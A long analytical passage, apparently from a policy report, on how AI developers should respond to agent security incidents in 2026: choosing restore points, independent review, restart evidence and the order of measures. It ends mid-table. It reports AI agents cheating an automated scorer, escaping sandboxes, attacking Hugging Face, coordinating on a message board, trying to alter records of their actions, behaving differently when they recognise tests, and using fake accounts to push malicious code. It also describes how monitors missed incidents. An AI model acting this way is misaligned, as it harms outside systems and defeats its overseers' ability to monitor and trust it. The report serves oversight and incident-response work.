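The right date also tends to move earlier as an investigation goes on. On 5 July, responders found an administrator account. Agents had created the first such accounts on 26 June, so a team with only that clue might have chosen the copy from 25 June and restored the message board along with everything else. OpenAI later found that agents had written a file to Artifactory as early as 20 April, and it describes that as only the first known case.

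Rough estimates of when a compromise began can help staff choose which copy to restore. Suppose investigators believe it began between 10 and 30 days ago, with every day equally likely. A copy that is 20 days old has a 50 per cent chance of being clean, and each further day back, up to 30 days, adds 5 percentage points but loses another day of data. Losing those extra ten days does little harm to a store of software packages but may be unacceptable for customers' records, in which case staff would do better to keep a newer copy and inspect it.

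Staff can restore different parts of a system to different dates. They can rebuild programs from current source code, including the latest fixes, and take permissions from an older approved list. They can restore data from an old copy, then add later records after checking them. Because restoring an old copy can also bring back old security flaws, they should install any missing security fixes before reconnecting anything.

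Weights are harder to divide this way. Going back to an earlier checkpoint loses everything the model learned afterwards, including any later safety training. According to OpenAI, the July agents' training overlapped with the period when the message board and the route to the internet were open. A checkpoint from before 12 May would have predated the board, but might already have learned to cheat on its tasks. OpenAI could simply stop using the model, but a developer that has to keep one in service would have a much better choice if it had tested each saved checkpoint during training, because staff could see when the bad behaviour began to rise and restore a checkpoint from before then.

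## What does independent review add?

Most of what the public knows about the July response comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face themselves. OpenAI had to investigate agents it had trained, using records it had kept, and report on its own mistakes. In an independent review, people who don't answer to the company examine the same evidence.

### Four tests of independence

Reviewers can call themselves independent just because they work somewhere else. Four tests give a better idea of how independent they are:

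- **Who pays?** Reviewers who depend on a company's fees have a reason to keep it happy.
- **Who sets the scope?** A company can keep an awkward subject out of the report by keeping it out of the assignment.
- **What access do the reviewers have?** If the company picks the records, reviewers can check only what it picked.
- **Who controls publication?** The public learns nothing from a finding that the company can remove.

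A review can be financially independent but have little access to information, or the reverse. An accountant auditing a company is paid by that company but sees nearly everything, while a journalist takes no money from it and may see very little.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI asked Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, to investigate the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their report on 26 August.

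METR took no payment from OpenAI but used its models for free, and Wijk and colleagues estimate that this use was worth about $400,000. METR could probably have afforded this, since according to its *Updates* it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the previous six months. But it could not have bought the transcripts, so it depended on OpenAI much more for access than for funds.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

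1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misconduct?

OpenAI asked for the last question to be included. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and its own investigation and planned fixes. It was therefore outside the reviewers' scope to ask why staff let the run continue on 27 June, or why they took five and a half hours to begin stopping runs on 19 July.

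Access was fairly good and improved with each visit. The reviewers interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample helps reconstruct the attack, but it can't show what share of the board's users joined in, because it mostly leaves out those who didn't. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

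To check that this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. But a sample of 100 can't rule out a small gap. If missing agents had written 2 per cent of the messages, there would have been a 13 per cent chance that the sample included none of them.

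The largest gap in the reviewers' access was the internal model that powered about 95 per cent of the attacking agents. The reviewers couldn't run it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Locking the weights had contained the model but also prevented the reviewers from changing one condition at a time to see whether the agents would behave differently.

OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. The reviewers gave the company a private report with more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Such a statement lets a company keep a secret but makes it hard to hide that it has removed something important. OpenAI also commented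 on emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made some changes in response.

### What the reviewers found

The most important finding, from Wijk and colleagues, is that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, written before the review, gives the usual explanation at the time, that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce a correct answer to any task within hours of starting the message board, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

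As far as the reviewers know, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat. Guarding the answers more closely would therefore have done little to prevent the attack. Removing the impossible tasks would probably have helped more. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

The review also gives a much fuller account of how the agents organised themselves. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Stopping it would have disrupted the group, but only 9 of 30 agents that the reviewers picked at random had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

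Of 533 agents using the board while the attack was growing, more than 90 per cent soon joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. They thought joining would help the group cheat, and they were generally inclined to help other agents. A responder who sees one agent misbehaving on a shared board should therefore assume that most agents reading the board will join in.

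OpenAI's report covers a longer period, including the precursors in training and the aftermath. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. The reviewers partly fill this gap. According to them, OpenAI clearly instructed the agents to use only the intended flaw and told them that any other approach would fail. It would therefore be hard to blame the attack on a failure to rule out cheating in the instructions.

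The two reports largely agree on concealment. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the reviewers' data showed clear interest in altering the record of their actions. In the cases the reviewers saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. This agreement is useful because OpenAI had an obvious interest in the milder explanation, but the reviewers relied on records that OpenAI supplied.

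### Using AI to read the evidence

The reviewers could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. If each held 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for one transcript and about 65 working years for all of them.

The reviewers gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Sol was an awkward choice because about 5 per cent of the attacking agents had run on the same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and it made mistakes that the reviewers didn't catch for some time. They found no case of it lying, but aren't confident they would have noticed.

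Anthropic had similar trouble when it tested whether new monitors would have caught its own incidents. One type of monitor missed the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, because the monitor classified the whole environment as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. Reviewers could reduce this risk by using models from at least two developers and by having people read a random sample of passages without seeing the AI's summary first. Neither precaution would cost much compared with $400,000 of computing.

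### The sessions Anthropic left out

Anthropic's July review found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs. The company meant to include every run in which Claude might have had internet access, but it searched for those runs with an AI agent and missed some.

Anthropic staff found the missing batch in August while assembling transcripts for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's systems. The outside review was useful before METR published anything, because staff had to compile a full set of records for a reader who might ask what was missing.

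Anthropic then searched far more widely, scanning about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

The result is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of a search. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 per cent of the time. Finding all four rules out a catch rate below about 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and only if nobody adjusted the search to find them. The first scan could also easily miss misconduct that never left the company's network, such as agents passing notes through an internal server.

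Anthropic also changed its mind about the three original incidents. In July it considered them closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September the company thought Claude had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. Anthropic made this correction after taking more time and using better methods, but before METR had reported, so a company can revise a flattering explanation without being forced to.

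### What a clean result is worth

Raftari concludes from the missed incident that "an audit is only as credible as its coverage". To see how much coverage matters, suppose that before a review there is a 50 per cent chance that exactly one run contains a serious breach. The reviewers then find nothing.

| Share of runs reviewed | Chance of spotting the breach if its run is reviewed | Chance that there is a breach after a clean result |
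|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 80% | 22% |
| 50% | 95% | 34% |
| 50% | 80% | 38% |

When reviewers see only half the runs, a better search barely helps. The example also assumes, generously, that the omitted runs are no riskier than the others. The poor record-keeping that hides a run from reviewers may have hidden it from monitors too.

A company can show how many of its runs the transcripts cover by comparing the number of transcripts with an independent count of runs, such as the records of the system that launched them or the bills for computing time. It can test its search by having someone else plant transcripts of known misconduct among the real ones. If the search finds every one of 59 planted transcripts, it probably catches at least 95 per cent of similar ones. The company would also have to show that nobody had altered the logs.

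The same standard applies to reviewers. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised more detail. Without figures for how much the scan covered, this result is about as informative as Anthropic's first review.

### Comparison with accident investigators

Some readers of the August report objected that OpenAI had let too few people review too short a period, and that nobody should call a review independent if the company can edit it. They wanted the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a plane crash.

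The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency funded by Congress. It can subpoena records and witnesses, it decides which questions to pursue, and it publishes its own conclusions. Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts to an investigation but don't take part in deciding the probable cause. The board can't fine anyone or change the rules, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to resist an investigation.

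Wijk and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They note that OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them broader data when they reported gaps, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected their judgement during drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it supports the critics, because NTSB investigators don't depend on an airline to invite them back after the next crash.

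METR had already described the same problem in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined several developers. METR wrote that its need for good relations with companies had led it to set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.

The closest equivalent for computer security was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022 with members from government and industry. The board had no subpoena power, but in a 2024 report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, it concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. A board can therefore reach harsh conclusions without that power if the company cooperates.

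The board's weakness was that the department could dismiss its members. In January 2025 the department dismissed them, along with the members of its other advisory committees, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. Government funding and official status did not prevent this. A permanent investigator of AI incidents would need members whom neither the companies nor a new administration could easily remove.

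### METR's proposal

METR published its own plan in July, before it began work at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing those investigations. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, so reviewers would have to be selective.

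The plan calls for two kinds of answer. One covers what happened, including whether the agents deceived people and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The other covers the root cause, such as whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. To answer both, reviewers would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
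- read complete transcripts, or have the environments needed to recreate the incident
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests retraining a model without certain parts of its data to see whether the behaviour changes. Retraining a large model would be very expensive, so it makes sense only after cheaper methods have narrowed the cause to a few candidates.

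In the August investigation, the reviewers had access to staff interviews and most of the transcripts, but they couldn't run the main model, and examining its training was outside their scope. The investigation therefore produced a good account of what the agents did and said, but it was not a root-cause investigation. METR expects a full root-cause investigation to take weeks or months, and its staff spent six days at OpenAI.

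### Wider access since September

METR's agreement with Anthropic is closer to the plan. It covers all four incidents and lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can read transcripts outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. As of 5 November, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents, but the list also omits the August report on OpenAI, so METR may have published one without listing it.

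CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a later, broader arrangement. On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. METR may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may redact only limited categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

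| Test | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, October terms | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors, with about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI | Donors, with equipment and offices from Anthropic | Congress |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on the questions. | METR may assess risks, incidents and safety practices. | The board, within its legal duties |
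| Access | Selected transcripts and interviews, but not the main model | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Power to subpoena records and witnesses |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact anything non-public. | No prior approval, with limited redactions | The board publishes its own findings. |

The October terms are a clear improvement on paper, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily and could presumably withdraw them. They also carry a security risk, because a reviewer with an employee's access is another target for intruders. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

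Redactions can weaken a review even when the company gives the reviewer broad access. On 5 November METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's AI development is accelerating. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had unprecedented access to internal data and judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The study was separate from the incident investigation and the October arrangement, so it doesn't show how well the new terms work.

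OpenAI has also let outsiders test one of its main remedies. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood tried to find weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several new ones. This is a reason to doubt that the monitors would reliably catch a different attack from the one in July, though it doesn't settle whether they would have caught that one.

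An outside evaluator and a company can also agree on a result but disagree about what it means. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found this model the most aggressive they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being evaluated. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only under evaluation would be no safer in use. Like Anthropic, the institute was not a disinterested party, because it had run the test in which the incident happened.

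### Outside auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for each company to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so each company can probably choose its own auditor and negotiate the auditor's pay, scope, access and right to publish, which determine whether the auditor is independent.

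## What evidence should be required before a restart?

OpenAI brought its rebuilt package server, Artifactory, online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server went live.

The restart probably looked safe at the time. Staff had blocked the flaw that gave agents administrator rights and removed the shared credential that agents had used with it. OpenAI's chronology also records that three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed at 12:56 on 6 July. Three failures are weak evidence of safety, because a method that works 60 per cent of the time would still fail three times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. Agents also had another 35 hours to find a different method.

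### Removing the cause

The repair dealt with the exploit that staff knew about but left in place most of the conditions that had allowed it. OpenAI identified some of these conditions only later, so nobody could have listed them all on 7 July.

| What contributed to the first compromise | State on 7 July |
|---|---|
| A flaw that gave agents administrator rights | Blocked |
| A credential shared by many workloads | Removed from new workloads |
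| A server that agents could reach and that could itself reach the internet | Still in place, with tighter limits on requests |
| A shared place to leave notes | Wiped, but agents could make another |
| Tasks that no model had ever solved | Still in the test |
| A model whose training had rewarded it for probing its surroundings | Still in use |
| No chain-of-thought monitoring of these evaluations | Still none |

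Staff can check each fix by asking what agents could still do if it were the only one made. If staff had closed only the administrator flaw, an agent stuck on an impossible task would still have had a reason to look for a way out and a server to try. If they had instead removed the server, as OpenAI did after 20 July, agents couldn't have used later flaws in it, though they might have attacked something else.

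In his September paper on the 2026 incidents, Raftari argues that a developer should restart only with evidence that it has dealt with the causal path, "not merely the last observed exploit". A full investigation of causes may take months. A developer that can't wait that long can restart with tighter limits, so that the causes it doesn't yet understand can do less harm. In July, for example, OpenAI could have given each run a fixed set of packages and no shared server until it knew why agents kept attacking the server.

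### The parts of a restart decision

Raftari calls his version of recertification "evidence-based reauthorization". Most of the parts below come from his proposal, but the clean baseline comes from ordinary recovery practice.

1. A causal account explains why the incident happened, which earlier warnings belong to it and what remains uncertain.
2. Corrected controls address each cause, and staff have evidence that each control works.
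3. In an adversarial test, a separate team or agent tries to defeat those controls under supervision.
4. A clean baseline records what staff restored and how the system now behaves.
5. A named person makes the decision and answers for it.
6. Limits state which model, tasks, tools and network connections the permission covers, and when it expires.

Raftari would put the limits in a record that ties permission to one model version, one set of targets and tools, a time limit and a computing budget. A control program would check that the permission was still valid before each consequential action. The permission wouldn't carry over to a new model or a longer test, so somebody would have to decide again whether to allow it.

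The adversarial test needs a clear standard for passing. Raftari would require harm to stay limited even when the model keeps searching for a way out, so good behaviour by the model isn't enough. He would test two situations. In one, the network is sealed but contains hidden weaknesses, as at OpenAI. In the other, the task description says the network is closed when it is open, as in Anthropic's incidents. In that case, the agent should notice the contradiction, stop and report it.

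He also suggests scoring each layer of protection from 0 to 1 and judging the system by its lowest score. Suppose five layers score 0.9 and monitoring scores 0.3. The average of 0.8 looks respectable, but the system scores 0.3 because capable agents will probably find the weak layer. If the layers fail independently, an alternative is to multiply the scores. Six layers at 0.9 each then give only 0.53, although none looks weak.

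In July, it was unclear who at OpenAI was responsible for the decision, and the company promised in its August plan to settle this. The person who approves a restart probably shouldn't be in charge of the research that the pause is delaying.

Raftari's framework is a reasonable starting point, but he acknowledges that nobody has tested it and that some of its controls could make cyber tests more expensive or less realistic. If ordinary controls worked equally well at lower cost, he would count that against his proposal.

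### Safety cases

A safety case is one way to put this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. According to Anthropic, a safety case for AI should ideally end in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe, and a full one could run to hundreds of pages.

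The argument has a main claim, supporting claims and evidence for each. For the July evaluations, the main claim would have been that agents wouldn't harm outside systems. It might have rested on three supporting claims:

- Agents can't get out of the sandbox.
- If they do get out, monitors will detect it and staff will stop them in time.
- Agents aren't inclined to try.

On 7 July, the evidence for the first claim was mostly that staff had closed one known route. There was no chain-of-thought monitor to support the second, and the agents' recent conduct contradicted the third. A reviewer could have seen that this case was weak without knowing about the flaw that agents used next.

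OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on 29 September. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines recommend several kinds of evidence that would also be useful for a restart. They say developers should attack their sandboxes using checkpoints from their own training runs, test every service that a model could touch, and store transcripts where nobody can edit them.

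The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, so they don't cover deployment and may not have covered July's evaluations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, goes further, stating that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its review doesn't seem to be mandatory.

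In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the outside commentator thezvi thinks the September proposals would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but isn't sure they would be enough. The developer that wants permission to proceed usually also writes the safety case. By 1 December, OpenAI was proposing that all companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit, but it left open who would enforce this.

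### How much a clean test proves

A safety case will usually include a test in which nothing went wrong. How much this proves depends on the number of runs. If each run has a probability p of going wrong, and the runs are independent, the chance that all n runs are clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−np).

If a system has probability p of failing on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. After n clean runs, a team can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

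If 3,000 runs produce no bad events, the rate of bad events is below about 1 in 1,000. A developer that does 100,000 runs a day could still have up to about 100 bad events daily.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the rate | Bad events still possible in 100,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

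The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. If one bad event occurs, the team needs about 4,740 runs instead of 3,000 to claim the same limit of 1 in 1,000.

If a team keeps testing until the system passes, it may also pass by chance. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 runs, so a 3,000-run test has a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. If the team applies an ineffective fix after each failed test and tests again, the chance of at least one pass in ten tests is 40 per cent. The record of a restart decision should therefore include the failed tests as well as the last one.

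The rule also assumes that runs are independent, which wasn't true in July. Suppose a team tests 30 batches of 100 agents, the agents in each batch share a server, and any agent that finds a way out tells the others. Then in each batch, either no agents escape or almost all of them do. The 3,000 clean runs count as only about 30 independent trials, and the rule of three puts the escape rate below about one batch in ten. Adding more batches would help much more than adding runs to the same 30.

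The result is weaker still if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of them and always behaves well when it does. Only 300 of the 3,000 runs are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. The team also wouldn't know which 300 runs to count. OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that block further progress. This is sensible, but a threshold only helps if the developer can measure recognition reliably.

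### Testing the conditions behind the incident

A large test can still miss the problem if it uses the wrong tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Suppose that agents escape in one run out of 500 on unsolved tasks, and that escapes are 47 times rarer on solved ones, which is the ratio for discussion on the board. The escape rates are invented, and discussing a task isn't the same as escaping. But the example shows how strongly the choice of tasks can affect a test of 3,000 runs:

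| Tasks in the test | Chance that all 3,000 runs are clean |
|---|---|
| Solved tasks only | 88% |
| A random mix of all 898 | 24% |
| Unsolved tasks only | 0.2% |

A team that tested only solved tasks would very likely approve the restart. This is an easy mistake to make because solved tasks are the ones engineers know work properly. On 7 July, OpenAI could have used its own past results to list the unsolved tasks.

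Removing impossible tasks from routine evaluations is a good fix, but the restart test should still include some, inside a sealed environment. New evaluations will contain impossible tasks that nobody has identified, and staff need to know whether an agent will give up safely when it is given one. The test must also give agents as much time as they will get in real use, because July's agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they could work.

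OpenAI had already used tests based on real failures for a different model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that behaved badly during limited internal use, in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sessions. It then restored limited access. OpenAI reports that when models did better on these tests, they also behaved more safely in real use.

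This is useful evidence that tests based on incidents can predict behaviour, although it comes from the company that ran them. But these tests mainly protect against a repeat of the same incident. After the July restart, agents used a different flaw and a different way of leaving notes, which a test that only replayed June's events could have missed. A restart needs both a replay of past incidents and an open-ended attempt to break out.

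### The restarts of August

After finding that its agents were connected to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff fairly quickly restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided for each workload whether it could resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

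Some workloads had resumed by 18 August, but many involving Astra, a more capable model then in development, had yet to move to safer systems. OpenAI moved safety research first. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August, while smaller runs tested the safeguards and the models' behaviour. This was much better than the July restart, because OpenAI could learn from a small run before risking a large one.

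The published evidence was thin, though. OpenAI described its new controls and estimated that monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered. It said testers had attacked its research environments to look for weaknesses ("red-teaming"), but gave no results. It did not show how well the controls worked or say who had approved each restart.

Anthropic also restarted in stages. According to Raftari, it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models but paused its own evaluations only briefly. Its conditions for outside tests, such as checking the network configuration before every evaluation, are specific enough to verify each time. But its first review had missed an incident, so its account of the causes was incomplete when it stopped and restarted its own tests. Anthropic later delayed training new models for six weeks, but it said the decision was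 unrelated to any security incident, so that case isn't comparable.

### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused again in September after a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. This time its monitoring worked well. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But containment had failed, as it had in July.

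During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's findings. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. They escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and communicated with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

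This restart had the best published evidence of any in 2026. OpenAI ran an adversarial test, admitted that its defences had failed the test, and described the kinds of weakness it had found. According to the statement quoted by Asianet Newsable, OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online while hiding their actions from its monitors. There could still be a difficult way, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. News reports of the restart don't say how many attempts the agents made or how often they still escaped after the repairs, so nobody outside the company can apply the rule of three.

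OpenAI's conclusion depends heavily on its monitors, in which METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. The groups published this on 22 October. OpenAI announced the restart a day later, three weeks after training had resumed, so the public had no chance to question the evidence beforehand.

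OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity through its new monitoring. According to Business Today, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. These figures suggest that OpenAI dated the escape to 9 July or later, although agents had regained internet access early on 8 July. Like OpenAI's earlier claim about its monitors, the replay is much better evidence that the monitoring would catch a close repeat than that it would catch a new kind of attack.

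The September pause is over, but the new restrictions remain. In November, OpenAI said that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that teams of its strongest models continuously try to break its containment. Continuous testing is better than a single test before a restart, because a change to any service could open a new way out of containment. OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which wasn't part of the September pause, after it did worse than its predecessor on honesty and on staying within its permissions. The cancellation makes the company's reviews somewhat more credible, because it shows that a poor result can stop a release.

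### Renewing permission in other fields

Other fields have formal rules for deciding whether a system may keep operating. NIST's Special Publication 800-37 covers information systems used by US federal agencies. A senior manager, called the authorising official, reviews the security plan, the assessment results and a list of unfixed weaknesses. The official then accepts the risk on the agency's behalf or refuses permission to operate. Permission lasts until a set date or continues under regular monitoring, and events such as a significant change to the system or a newly discovered threat can trigger a new decision.

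AI developers could adopt most of this with little change. The list of unfixed weaknesses is especially useful because a restart rarely has to wait for every repair, but someone should have to sign for those that remain. The main drawback is that the official works for the agency that wants to use the system.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Changes that the provider described and assessed in advance don't count, so a provider can prepare some repairs before it needs them.

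An incident doesn't by itself trigger a new assessment, so a provider that restored the same system unchanged after a serious failure might not need one. Other duties to correct the problem could still apply. For many high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The Act mostly excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, so it would probably not have covered the model behind the July attack.

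The Boeing 737 MAX is the closest parallel to OpenAI's failed restart. After one of the aircraft crashed in October 2018, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to respond if flight-control software wrongly pushed the nose down. The aircraft kept flying with the same software, and a second crash followed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The reminder had dealt with the symptom, but the software could still act on a faulty reading from a single sensor.

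Regulators worldwide then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not clear it to return until November 2020. Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act. Pilots had to train in a simulator, and airlines had to modify and test-fly each aircraft before it carried passengers again. European regulators did their own review and approved the aircraft two months after the FAA.

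An AI developer would find some of this hard to copy. Engineers can feed a flight computer the same false sensor reading repeatedly and expect the same response, while an AI agent may respond differently each time. More importantly, the FAA could keep the aircraft grounded for 20 months regardless of what Boeing wanted, whereas OpenAI decided for itself when to end its pauses.

Even a review that thorough is evidence only about what it examined. The 2020 review of the 737 MAX concentrated on the flight controls. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at the factory had not put back the bolts that held it.

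## In what order should the measures be applied?

OpenAI used several of the right measures in early July 2026, but applied them in an order that made them less effective. For example, staff rebuilt Artifactory before the people leading the response knew about the message board, so the rebuild erased evidence of how the agents were working together.

### What each measure needs from the others

Each of the six measures depends on results from some of the others, and a restart depends on all of them.

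| Measure | What it needs | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance signals | Logs that agents can't edit, and a separate credential for each run | A list of the runs, files and credentials involved, and the date of the first compromise |
| Monitoring of the rate of spread | Records that link each compromise to its source | An estimate of how long responders have and how widely they must contain |
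| Sandboxes | A list of the runs and models to isolate | A closed path, so that an intruder can't steal new credentials or reinfect rebuilt machines |
| Credential rotation | The list of exposed credentials, and a closed path | Old credentials that no longer work, and an alert if anyone tries one |
| Reproducible baselines | The date of the first compromise, and new credentials | A clean system, and a record of past behaviour to compare it with |
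| Independent review | Complete logs and a preserved copy of the model | A check on the company's account of the cause |
| Restart decision | Evidence from all six measures | Permission to run, with limits |

Most of the order follows from the table: isolate, trace, rotate, rebuild, test and then restart. But isolation and tracing depend on each other, because staff need the logs to know what to isolate and need to isolate the agents to protect the logs. Staff should therefore first isolate everything that might be involved, then release whatever they can rule out using the logs.

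Some of these inputs have to exist before the incident, such as a separate credential for each run and a record of how the system behaved before it was compromised. A company without them can still respond, but it has to isolate, replace and rebuild much more because it can't rule anything out.

Mistakes in an early step also limit what later steps can achieve. Suppose an intruder has copied 40 credentials, and staff identify 90 per cent of them from the logs and successfully replace 95 per cent of those. About six stolen credentials still work. Replacing every identified credential would leave four working, while identifying all 40 and replacing 95 per cent would leave two, so a better list would help more than more careful replacement.

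### A harmful package, hour by hour

In this invented example, an AI developer lets its own coding agent maintain an open-source package that outside users install about 600 times an hour. At 09:20 on a Monday, the agent publishes a version containing a program that copies access tokens from any machine that installs it. At 10:00 an automatic check raises an alert because the published file doesn't match one built from the reviewed source code.

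| Time since alert | Decision | Who decides, and on what evidence | What would send the response back |
|---|---|---|---|
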